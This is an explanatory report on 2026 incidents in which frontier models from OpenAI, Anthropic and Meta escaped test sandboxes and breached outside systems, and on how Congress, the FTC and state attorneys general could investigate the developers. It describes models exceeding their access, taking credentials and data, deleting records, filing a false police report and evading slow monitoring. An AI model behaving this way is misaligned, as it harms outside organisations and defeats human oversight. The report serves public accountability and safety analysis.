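# Government investigation of frontier AI developers: the proposals and the case against them

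## Why governments are investigating frontier AI developers

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are the best-known examples. The press often calls these developers "frontier labs" because, as Fortune (2026) explained, they build the most advanced systems. Laws usually identify frontier models by a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer.

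In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each acknowledged that their models had broken into outside organisations' computer systems during testing. Those admissions and later warnings from researchers led to demands for official investigations to establish the facts about companies' conduct. Some investigators can issue a subpoena, a legally binding order to produce documents or testify, while others rely on voluntary cooperation.

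### What a developer's safety practices consist of

Developers do much of their safety work before releasing a model. Their staff test what the model can do, including whether it could carry out a cyberattack, and use the results to decide which safeguards it needs on release. Independent evaluators, which are outside organizations that test a developer's models or check its safety practices, do some of this testing.

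Containment means testing a model in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment from which its actions should not reach the outside world, in case it does something dangerous. Monitoring means watching what the model does and reading any reasoning it writes out. Security covers access rights, passwords and the protection of the model itself. In incident response, staff stop the run, work out what went wrong and tell anyone harmed. A safety incident is an event in which a model causes or nearly causes harm that its developer did not intend.

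These practices depend on one another. Developers often switch off a model's ordinary safeguards for hacking tests to find out the most it can do. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) concedes that this is safe only while containment holds. When containment fails, monitoring is the next safeguard that could stop the model, and in the 2026 cases it was mostly slow. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) lists fixes to nearly every practice named above, including network protections, alerting and a more centralised incident response.

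### The incidents of July and August 2026

The first public account came from a victim, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had got into its systems and accessed some internal datasets and credentials. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) records that the company had reported the incident to law enforcement and did not yet know which model was responsible.

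Five days later OpenAI (2026) said the models were its own. During an internal test of their hacking ability, they had escaped their sandbox and searched for the test's answers on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI published a longer account on 26 August. The models had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They had also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI's own network. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot" for itself and the world.

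The July announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Its staff reviewed 141,006 test runs and on 30 July reported three incidents, across six runs, in which versions of its model Claude had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. The earliest happened in April. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed the intrusions.

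On 5 August, Mann reported in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, citing unnamed sources, that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had breached a company and changed its internal systems. Meta confirmed a breach later that day, according to Pardesi, Sultan and Dey of Reuters. The public radio reporter Huo (2026) described Meta's statement as "very brief and vague" in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*. Meta promised a full retrospective once it had the facts.

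Irregular, an outside testing company, supplied the test environment in both Anthropic's and Meta's incidents. Its spokesperson told Reuters that Meta's incident involved the same fault Anthropic had already disclosed, and that no issue remained open. OpenAI's models, by contrast, exploited a previously unknown flaw to get out of an environment on OpenAI's own infrastructure. Because Irregular's mistake exposed at least two developers' tests to the open internet, an inquiry that questioned only the developers would leave out a company with much of the relevant knowledge.

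Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, said that she was surprised by how long the companies took to detect the behaviour, and that nobody had been watching the tests in real time (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*).

### A resignation and a voluntary accord

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in a series of posts on X. The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He said that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes" (Fortune, 2026), and that Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were locked in a race.

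Coxon's testimony drew wide attention, but how strongly it supports an investigation is less clear. He had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his shares there would have vested, which counts in favour of his sincerity, though he still held equity in OpenAI. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but feared that a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners later. His testimony therefore gives a reason to expect breaches, but identifies no particular breach to investigate. Evan Hubinger, a scientist still at Anthropic, said Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. The testimony also moved politicians. The Business Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings* describes calls for new rules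 that week from Democrats and a smaller number of Republicans.

The White House preferred voluntary agreements to mandatory rules. In June, President Trump signed an order under which developers could voluntarily share new models with the government. In August, his staff reviewed a framework for vetting models before release. Forlini (2026) reported that this framework was also voluntary and that the White House had no plans to publish it. On 29 September, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a one-page accord.

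The companies committed themselves to four measures:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use;
- an internal team to check that those controls work;
- an independent external auditor to assess them;
- an independent committee of the board to receive the reports and see that problems get fixed.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) points out that it has no penalties or means of enforcement and doesn't specify who picks the auditors or what standard they apply. The companies had already adopted or promised some of the measures, according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord does say that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

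Voluntary restraint has some value. The day before the signing, OpenAI held back a planned model, Astra 6.1, after internal testing found that it fell short of the company's safety standards (Hürriyet Daily News, *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge*, 2026). But under the accord, the auditors' reports go to the company's own board, and none of the four measures provides for sharing them with a government or the public. A day later, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, confirmed its own investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and others (Ruberry, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, 2026).

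### The argument from control of the evidence

The first argument for a state inquiry is that developers and their contractors hold nearly all the evidence from a test, including transcripts of what the model did, network logs and messages between staff. A victim can see only what happened on its own systems. Hugging Face's staff reconstructed the intrusion from more than 17,000 recorded events and still could not tell whose model had carried it out. When House Democrats wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic in August, their first complaint was that neither company had released the relevant logs, according to The Next Web's *House Democrats want AI CEOs under oath*.

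A later discovery at Anthropic strengthens this point and slightly changes it. In August, staff assembling transcripts for an outside reviewer found a set that their first search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, a break-in from January. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. There is no sign that anyone had hidden the break-in, and apparently nobody at the company knew about it for about seven months. Secrecy is therefore only part of the problem, because when only the company can read the evidence and it does not look, a serious incident can go unnoticed. An investigator with legal powers could at least require the company to look.

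The companies also have an interest in how these incidents are reported. Both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, and each company's first account was milder than its second. OpenAI's July post credited its own security team with discovering the suspicious activity. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published five weeks later, added that in late May an internal team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July had not grasped the significance of this, and testing resumed.

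Anthropic's July post described its three incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the match between a model's behaviour and what its developer intends. It said the models had mistaken real targets for part of the exercise. Anthropic later withdrew much of that explanation. Its researchers concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence with a bias towards carrying on, and that the company should not have relied so heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. The later assessment also says that one model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. The July post had described stolen credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of data.

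Neither episode shows deceit. The companies published the corrections themselves, and Anthropic had hurried to disclose, as most people would want it to. A defender of voluntary disclosure could fairly cite both episodes as examples of the system working. But each time, the first account came from the company with the most to lose, and the public could not check it before the correction appeared.

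The Next Web's article argues that the company involved disclosed every incident itself and that no regulator caught any of them. It is right about regulators in the three developers' cases, but Hugging Face published before OpenAI did, and journalists had Meta's story before Meta confirmed it. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's announcement. Activity inside OpenAI's network triggered it, so the company would probably have learned of the intrusion anyway, but it is impossible to know whether it would have told the public. Anthropic started looking because OpenAI had disclosed its incident. Much of what the public learned that summer therefore came out because one victim, Hugging Face, had good detection, which the organisations that Claude had reached lacked.

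A government body did find one incident, in its own testing. On 28 July, security staff at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for the British government, noticed odd data transfers from one of its tests. They stopped the runs within an hour of the alert, and AISI published an account a week later. In 10 of 122 runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Most of this came from Anthropic's Mythos 5. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and its investigators found no resulting real-world harm. The episode suggests that public officials can interpret this kind of evidence when they have it, and AISI had it because it had run the test. But AISI had also made some of the same mistakes as the companies, including running the test without monitoring designed to watch it live.

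Finally, most of the people who bear the risk don't decide how much to spend on containment. Hugging Face had to rebuild machines and replace credentials after a test it had no part in. One of Anthropic's models uploaded a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, said in NPR's article that the American people bear the consequences of developers' unsafe decisions. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) expressed a similar worry in a letter to Meta, arguing against waiting for a more consequential incident before setting federal standards.

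The state may not have to do the investigating itself. METR, an independent evaluator, and the research group Redwood Research examined the behaviour of OpenAI's models and published their own report. Anthropic's agreement with METR is broad. It covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information. That may be better access than many officials would know how to ask for. But the developer grants this access, negotiates its terms and could decline next time. Anthropic's agreement runs for eight weeks at first, and both sides must agree to any extension. A subpoena matters most when a company declines, and so far the two developers with the most to explain have been fairly forthcoming.

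### Public opinion and the case against

Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that 64% of Americans said AI was developing "too fast" in a September poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. The question was about speed, so someone who gave that answer might want a pause or a law and have no opinion on investigations. The figure shows that legislators have an audience for the subject, but not that they have a mandate to investigate.

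Opponents argue that legislators and their staff lack the technical knowledge to read the evidence or recognise an evasive answer. They say an inquiry could itself do harm, because companies might write down and publish less if they expect their candour to be used against them, or politicians might use hearings against their enemies. They expect the resulting rules to be badly designed or impossible to enforce, because technology moves faster than legislation. They also expect that a new agency set up to apply the rules would be too slow, become a political instrument, or suffer regulatory capture and end up serving the firms it regulates. MeriTalk quoted Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, voicing the general worry about "smothering the whole marketplace with red tape". These are predictions that can be tested against the record of earlier inquiries and regulators, and they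 do not change the facts about the summer's incidents or about who holds the logs.

Through 2026, the members of Congress most eager to investigate were in the minority party, which cannot convene hearings or issue subpoenas. Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January 2027 and gain subpoena power.

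## How Congress investigates a company

The US Constitution does not mention congressional investigations, but in *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927) the Supreme Court ruled that the power to make laws includes the power to gather information for them and to compel people to provide it. Each chamber gives this power to its committees. The majority party chairs the committees and decides what they investigate, so members of the minority can request information but cannot compel anyone to provide it.

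Committees usually start by sending a letter or asking for a briefing. If the company resists, they can move on to a transcribed interview, a public hearing, a subpoena and finally a charge of contempt. After the incidents of summer 2026, members of Congress sent OpenAI and Anthropic letters and briefing requests and, as far as the public record shows, went no further. Committees did go further in December, when they questioned Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, about AI chips that had reached China despite US export controls. His case did not concern model safety, but it shows that Congress can question the head of a technology company when the majority wants answers.

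### Letters

Any member of Congress can write to a company, but the company can legally ignore the letter or answer only part of it. Even a misleading answer carries little legal risk if the members wrote on their own. The federal false-statements law covers inquiries authorised by a committee or other office of Congress, and probably does not cover letters from individual members. The pressure to answer therefore comes from publicity and the possibility that the sender will later have subpoena power.

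On 10 August, Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, and 28 other House Democrats sent OpenAI 23 questions, with answers due on 24 August. In their letter (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026), they asked OpenAI to publish its logs of the Hugging Face intrusion. They also asked how often in the past year a model in use inside the company had acted outside its authorised limits, whether anyone had warned of such an incident, and what instructions and scoring incentives the models had received. Twenty-two members signed a separate letter to Anthropic. According to The Next Web, they asked why the company's testing partner had failed to detect the intrusions.

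OpenAI answered on 31 August, a week late. It told the members that it was building automated shutdown capabilities, would monitor its models' use of digital tools more closely, and had made the internet harder to reach during safety tests, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026). It did not send the logs. It referred the members to public material, including a conference presentation, a blog post, the assessment by METR and Redwood Research, and technical reports from Hugging Face and the software company JFrog.

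Two days later Casar (2026) called this answer insufficient and listed nine matters that OpenAI had left open. They included how many times its models had reached the internet without permission, what happened to the credentials and data they took, and whether OpenAI had told any government agency about the incident. Anthropic had not released its logs either. Casar also said that Anthropic failed to answer most of the questions fully and did not address how often models it used internally had acted outside their containers (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses*, 2026). He gave both companies until 15 September to respond more fully.

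The demand for logs was the weakest part of Casar's request because he wanted OpenAI to publish them, and a complete record of a successful break-in could help other attackers. OpenAI would have found it harder to justify refusing to show the logs to members of Congress in confidence. It also left several of his questions about numbers and dates unanswered, though answering those would not have posed the same risk.

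Casar's sixth question had asked whether anyone inside or outside OpenAI had warned it about the risk. On 29 October, Casar and 19 colleagues wrote to OpenAI again, according to *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers* (Constantin, 2026). They said that two employees had told executives, months before the break-in, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models in tests. Citing The New York Times, they added that executives had replied that the tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time. OpenAI's August reply had not mentioned these warnings.

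The October letter mainly concerned three safety researchers whom OpenAI had fired, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI had reportedly checked their phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research. The members sent 11 sets of questions, with answers due on 13 November, about what the three had shared and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising concerns. OpenAI had already said publicly that the researchers had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. The researchers say they never shared confidential information outside the company. The dispute matters for any future inquiry because employees are the obvious people to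 ask when a company does not answer.

Two Democratic senators also wrote to OpenAI in September. Blumenthal (2026) asked for a list of every incident in which its agents had escaped containment, and for the date the committee that advises OpenAI's board on safety learned of the breaches. He also asked whether OpenAI had restricted what METR and Redwood could see. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland wanted OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information needed to assess its models, according to Scripps News. That would let trained specialists examine the evidence, but it also depended on OpenAI's consent.

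### Briefings and requests from a committee

A briefing is a private meeting at which company staff answer questions from members or their aides. Nobody testifies under oath, and there is usually no transcript. A company can decline without penalty. Most agree, partly because they can explain sensitive details, such as an unfixed software flaw, in private. The public learns only what the participants choose to repeat.

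On 31 July Andy Ogles, the Republican chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee's cybersecurity subcommittee, and Delia Ramirez, its senior Democrat, asked OpenAI for a briefing on the Hugging Face incident. Their letter, which House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) posted, set no deadline and requested no documents. No account of a briefing appears to be public. A company can decline a chairman's request, but the chairman can then seek a subpoena, and lying to an authorised committee inquiry is a crime.

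Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an investigation of OpenAI on 9 September as chair of the Senate Homeland Security Committee's subcommittee on disaster management. He sent the company 16 questions and a request for records, both due on 1 October, according to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026). He asked about every incident since the company's founding in which its agents had compromised a test environment or an outside system.

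Hawley complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" about the unreleased model at the centre of the attack. He wrote that this model was involved in 95% of the agents' attack activity and that the outside assessors could not query it, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026). His main accusation was that OpenAI knew its agents were misbehaving and let the tests continue. METR's assessment could not settle this, because METR had mainly examined activity from 7 to 13 July and had not determined when OpenAI became aware of the problem. According to OpenAI, some staff noticed warning signs, but its leaders did not grasp their significance. Sworn interviews with those staff and leaders could establish who knew what and when. Written questions to the company are a poor way to find out, since its lawyers can draft the answers.

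OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said publicly that the company had already investigated extensively and published a detailed report. No fuller reply to Hawley appears to be public. There is also no public sign that the letters to OpenAI and Anthropic had led to a hearing or a subpoena by early December.

### Transcribed interviews and hearings

In a transcribed interview, members or committee staff question a witness in private and keep a word-for-word record. Attendance is formally voluntary, and the witness often does not take an oath, though lying is still a crime. To force someone to testify in private, a committee issues a subpoena for a deposition, which is always under oath.

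In a private session, one questioner can pursue a subject for hours. At a public hearing, each member typically gets about five minutes, and a practised witness can use up much of that time with a long answer. But voters and reporters can watch a hearing, so an evasive answer does the witness more harm. A company may decline an invitation to testify, and the committee must then decide whether to issue a subpoena. The majority schedules hearings, so Casar's group also wrote to Speaker Mike Johnson on 10 August to ask for public hearings at which the chief executives of the largest AI companies would answer under oath.

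The Nvidia inquiry moved much faster. US officials suspected that Alice Huang, a Chinese executive with whom Jensen Huang had a relationship, was in contact with a Chinese spy agency. She had worked for Megaspeed, a Singapore company under criminal investigation for possible chip smuggling. Three Republican House committee chairmen asked Jensen Huang for a briefing on 4 November. On 12 November they asked for a transcribed interview instead and gave him until the next evening to agree in writing "or a subpoena will be issued", according to The Vanguard USA's *House Chairs Set Nov. 13 Deadline for Huang, Nvidia Counsel* (2026). He appeared on 1 December, less than four weeks after the first request. By then, Casar had waited 16 weeks for full answers to his questions.

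Leaders of two House committees questioned Nvidia's Huang under oath for nearly 12 hours. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, said Huang acknowledged that some American AI chips had gone to China in breach of export rules, which Huang had previously denied, but did not specifically say they were Nvidia's (WXXI News, *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security*, 2026). Huang also testified that the White House had given him guidance on his testimony, and the committees received a copy of the guidance memo.

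The session also showed the limits of compulsion. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of Foreign Affairs, said that the phrases he heard most often were "I do not recall" and "I don't know". Lying under oath is a crime, but to convict a witness of pretending to forget, prosecutors must prove that the witness remembered. Huang also said that he had been regularly deleting messages, including his correspondence with President Trump, but would stop doing so. A subpoena cannot recover records that no longer exist. Destroying evidence to obstruct a congressional inquiry is a crime, but routine deletion before an inquiry opens usually is not. Investigators of AI developers could have the same problem with staff messages. Logs of model tests are more likely to survive because computers generate and store them automatically.

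Some of Huang's answers could be checked against other evidence. He said that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. But in November, the Justice and Commerce Departments had said that Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list in June 2025.

On 3 December Huang was the only witness at a public hearing of the Senate Banking Committee. Senators questioned him for more than three hours, Republicans as harshly as Democrats. At the end they voted, with no audible dissent, to subpoena Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick if he did not appear on 17 December as promised.

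### Subpoenas and their legal limits

Most House committee chairs can issue a subpoena alone, while Senate committees generally need either the agreement of the senior minority member or a vote. Committees can subpoena a company's staff and contractors as well as the company itself. Some employees might welcome a subpoena, because a private confidentiality agreement does not excuse a person from answering Congress. The researchers whom OpenAI fired could testify under subpoena despite any such agreement.

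The main limit on this power comes from *Watkins v. United States* (1957), in which the Supreme Court overturned the contempt conviction of a labour organiser who had refused to name former Communists to a House committee. The Court ruled that Congress may not expose people's private affairs just to expose them, or act as a prosecutor or a court. An inquiry needs a valid legislative purpose, meaning it must concern something Congress could pass a law on. A witness can be punished for refusing to answer only if he or she could see how the questions related to that subject.

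In *Trump v. Mazars* (2020), the Supreme Court added a stricter test for subpoenas seeking a president's personal records. House committees had subpoenaed Trump's accountants and banks for his financial records. The Court told judges to consider whether Congress could get what it needs elsewhere, whether the subpoena is broader than necessary, how well Congress has explained its purpose, and how heavily the demand burdens the president.

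Neither ruling would do much to help an AI developer withhold test logs. The *Mazars* test protects presidents, although it could matter if a committee wanted an executive's messages to Trump. An inquiry into model safety would easily meet the *Watkins* standard, because bills on the subject are already before Congress. One of them, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let officials order a company to shut down a dangerous model. Casar's August letter is open to a narrower objection, because he and his colleagues called for an investigation into "OpenAI's culpability" as well as new rules. Establishing guilt is not a legislative purpose in itself, so a careful committee would tie each question to a law it might write.

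A company usually cannot sue to block a congressional subpoena. The Supreme Court held in *Eastland v. United States Servicemen's Fund* (1975) that the Constitution's protection of legislative speech and debate bars such suits. The company instead has to refuse to comply and then defend its refusal. It cannot invoke the right against self-incrimination, as an individual can. It also cannot refuse on the grounds of trade secrecy, though committees often agree to keep sensitive documents confidential.

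### Contempt

When a witness defies a subpoena, the committee can vote to find that person in contempt and ask the full chamber to do the same. The chamber can then refer the case to the US attorney for the District of Columbia for criminal prosecution. A conviction carries one to twelve months in prison and a fine of up to $100,000, but it does not by itself force the witness to hand over the subpoenaed documents.

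Criminal prosecution for contempt of Congress depends on the Justice Department, which claims the right to decline a referral. The House referred four of Trump's associates for defying its inquiry into the 6 January 2021 attack on the Capitol. The department prosecuted Steve Bannon and Peter Navarro, who each served four months in prison, and declined to prosecute Mark Meadows and Dan Scavino. After Trump returned to office, the department stopped defending Navarro's conviction on appeal.

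The Justice Department answers to Trump until January 2029, and he lobbied Nvidia's board to reinstate Huang after Huang resigned in November. A referral against an executive whom the president favours would probably not lead to a prosecution during his term. But federal prosecutors generally have five years to bring a charge, so the next administration could still prosecute a refusal from 2027.

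Congress can also go to court without the Justice Department. A 1978 law lets the Senate ask a federal judge to order a private person or company to comply with a subpoena, and the judge can punish anyone who disobeys. In 2016 the Senate voted 96 to 0 to sue Carl Ferrer, the chief executive of the advertising site Backpage. About ten months after the subpoena, the court ordered him to hand over documents. The House has no such law but can authorise its own lawsuits. For an AI company in 2027 or 2028, a civil suit is probably the more serious threat. But a suit takes time, and House subpoenas lapse when a Congress ends, so a company could outlast one by litigating until January 2029.

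As a last resort, either chamber can order its own officers to arrest and hold a witness. The Supreme Court has upheld this power, but neither chamber has used it since the 1930s. Few companies let a dispute get close to that point. Because OpenAI and Anthropic had share sales ahead, they would have had to explain a contempt vote to investors.

### How much Congress learned

Critics call inquiries like these theatre, because politicians get attention while the companies carry on as before. Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026) calls Hawley's investigation a "mild concession" to public anger and predicts that OpenAI will not fully comply. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.) One way to test this criticism is to separate what members of Congress found out from what the public already knew.

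| Fact | Where it came from | What Congress added |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,200 OpenAI agents coordinated with one another, and some 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face | The assessment by METR and Redwood Research | Nothing new |
| OpenAI is building automated shutdown | OpenAI's own report | A restatement in the reply to Casar |
| Agents left nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website | Outside researchers | Blumenthal's questions about the posts |
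| Two employees had warned executives about poor monitoring | The New York Times, by the House members' account | Notice that OpenAI's August reply had left this out |
| The White House advised Huang on his testimony | Huang, under oath | The memo itself |
| Huang regularly deleted messages | Huang, under oath | A promise to keep them in future |

The critics are largely right about OpenAI so far. Even the automated shutdown that made headlines when OpenAI replied to Casar was already public, as The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) points out. The letters may have indirectly influenced how much OpenAI included in its long report, which it published on 26 August, two days after Casar's deadline. But reporters and state attorneys general were pressing the company at the same time, so it is impossible to say how much the letters contributed.

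The letters left a public record of what OpenAI had been asked. Because Casar had asked specifically about warnings, anyone who later read about the two employees could see that OpenAI had not mentioned them. That is a modest result, but it took little effort and did not require a subpoena.

The Nvidia inquiry produced new evidence within a month, which suggests that the letters failed mainly because nobody had the power, or the will, to insist on answers. The inquiry may also have changed the company's behaviour. The day before Huang's interview, Nvidia announced that it would hire a chief compliance officer and require customers to use software that tracks its chips. But Nvidia was unusually easy to investigate. Huang's relationship had become a national scandal, both parties were angry, and prosecutors were already investigating Megaspeed under existing export laws. Members also needed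 no technical training to ask about conversations, donations and customers. An inquiry into how a model escaped from a sandbox would have fewer of these advantages, and its most important evidence would be machine logs that most members could not read without help.

### Investigations announced for 2027

Senior Democrats have been studying a 181-page dossier that names hundreds of executives and companies to investigate once the party controls Congress, according to Political Wire's *Democrats Have a Plan to Investigate Corporate America* (2026), which quotes the Washington Sun. The list includes AI labs, technology giants, gas firms, private prisons and nursing home operators. Under *Watkins*, a committee's political motives do not invalidate an inquiry that also serves a legislative purpose, so a company could not defeat such an inquiry just by citing the dossier as proof that Democrats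 want exposure for its own sake.

Nvidia is the clearest target. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, has promised a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging investigation" of the company and the Commerce Department. Meeks wants public hearings with other Nvidia executives, its board members and several Trump administration officials. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) collects such announcements in the lawmakers' own words. Most of its entries from 24 November to 1 December concern Nvidia, and the rest deal with Google's treatment of schools and with contractors that supply technology to the Department of Homeland Security. None announces an inquiry into how developers test frontier models.

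Lawyers who advise companies expect Congress to investigate AI developers. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* predicts hearings, document requests and executive testimony on safety incidents and model testing from early 2027. It advises companies to catalogue their incidents now and check that their public statements match their internal records. House Democratic committee leaders have already asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. The request has no legal force, but any leaders who become chairs in January will be able to subpoena the records of particular incidents.

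If the administration refuses to hand over documents and witnesses, investigators may also turn to private companies instead, which risk more by refusing, according to National Law Review's *Preparing for Congressional Oversight in the 120th Congress*. But Robert Garcia, the incoming chairman of the House Oversight Committee, has said that his first priority is corruption in the Trump administration. Committees have limited staff and hearing time, and model safety will have to compete for both.

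Hawley will lose his chairmanship when Republicans go into the minority, and his investigation of OpenAI will then have subpoena power only if a Democratic chair adopts it. Casar has a more direct route to a subpoena. He sat on the Oversight Committee in 2026, and if he keeps his seat, he can ask Garcia to issue a subpoena covering the nine matters that OpenAI left open.

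## Investigations by the FTC and state attorneys general under existing law

In October 2026, while Democrats in Congress were still waiting for subpoena power, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used a similar power to order OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over documents, and then to order Anthropic executives to testify. The FTC enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. State attorneys general enforce similar state laws, and at least nine of them had sued OpenAI by mid-October. Most of these laws long predate frontier models, so it is uncertain how far they apply to a developer's testing and containment.

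### How an FTC investigation proceeds

The FTC's commissioners first approve a resolution that authorises legal demands on a stated subject. In November 2023 they approved one that covers AI products and services for ten years, so staff may not have needed a new vote in 2026. A commissioner can then sign a civil investigative demand, the FTC's equivalent of a subpoena, which requires the recipient to produce documents, answer written questions or testify under oath. The FTC can send one to anyone who may hold relevant evidence, including companies it does not suspect of wrongdoing.

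The recipient's lawyers must meet FTC staff within 14 days to discuss any problems with the demand, and staff often agree to narrow it. A company that still objects has 20 days to petition to limit or quash the demand, or less if the demand is due sooner. The commissioners decide these petitions themselves and rarely grant them. The FTC normally publishes the petitions, so filing one draws attention to the investigation.

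If the company refuses to comply, the FTC can ask a federal judge to enforce the demand. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court ruled that an agency's demand is valid if the inquiry is within the agency's authority, the demand is not too indefinite and the information is reasonably relevant. An AI developer would struggle to resist a demand under this test. If the judge orders the company to comply and it disobeys, the judge can hold it in contempt. The FTC's own lawyers bring the case, whereas Congress needs the Justice Department to bring a criminal contempt charge.

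At the end of an investigation, the commissioners can close the case, negotiate a settlement known as a consent order, or sue before the FTC's own administrative judge or in federal court. When they close a case, they often publish no findings. In July 2023 the FTC sent OpenAI a 20-page demand for information about data security and ChatGPT's false statements about real people, and no result appears to be public.

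The FTC must keep what it obtains through a civil investigative demand confidential, with exceptions for Congress and law enforcement agencies, including state attorneys general. The public may therefore learn little unless the FTC sues or settles. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act is better suited to public fact-finding because it lets the FTC order companies to describe their practices for a study, which the FTC usually publishes. The FTC used this power in a 2024 inquiry into partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers. On 28 October 2026 it used it again to question nine companies about personalised pricing, according to National Law Review's *FTC Launches Personalized Pricing and Compensation 6(b) Study*. It does not appear to have announced a similar study of how developers test frontier models.

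### The legal tests for deception and unfairness

Suppose a developer's published safety policy states that staff watch every hacking test live and stop any run that reaches the internet. In fact, nobody watches the tests at night. One night a model leaves its sandbox and copies customers' payment details from an online shop.

Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC would first have to identify a misleading claim. "Staff watch every test" is a false statement of fact. If the developer's policy had said only that the company "aims to" watch its tests, the developer could argue that it had described a goal rather than made a promise.

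The FTC would then ask how a reasonable customer would understand the claim. The developer might reply that ordinary subscribers never read safety policies. Business customers are more likely to read them, and the FTC can treat them as consumers too. Finally, the FTC would have to show that the claim was material. It presumes this for express claims, but the developer could try to rebut the presumption by arguing that monitoring internal tests makes no difference to the chatbot that people buy. That argument would be much weaker if the company had advertised itself as the safe choice. The FTC would not have to prove that anyone intended to deceive or suffered harm, so it could bring this case even if the model had never escaped.

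Under the test Congress wrote into the FTC Act in 1994, a practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. In the example, the theft of payment details would probably count as substantial injury. The shop's customers could not have avoided it, because they had never dealt with the developer. Hacking tests have benefits because they help a developer learn what its model can do, but the FTC would compare the injury with the small cost of watching the tests at night.

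Courts have accepted similar reasoning. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), a federal appeals court let the FTC pursue a hotel group for unfair practices after hackers had broken into its systems three times and stolen its guests' card details. The people harmed do not have to be the company's own customers. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), another appeals court upheld a ruling against a company whose website had let fraudsters create cheques on strangers' bank accounts.

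The real incidents of 2026 fit the unfairness test less well. The attack on Hugging Face is the best candidate, because it imposed real costs on a business. One of Anthropic's models sent a false homicide report to the Philadelphia police, but it is hard to say which consumer that injured. OpenAI's models visited websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau but, by OpenAI's account, read only public information. Those visits may be a serious warning about containment even if they injured no consumers.

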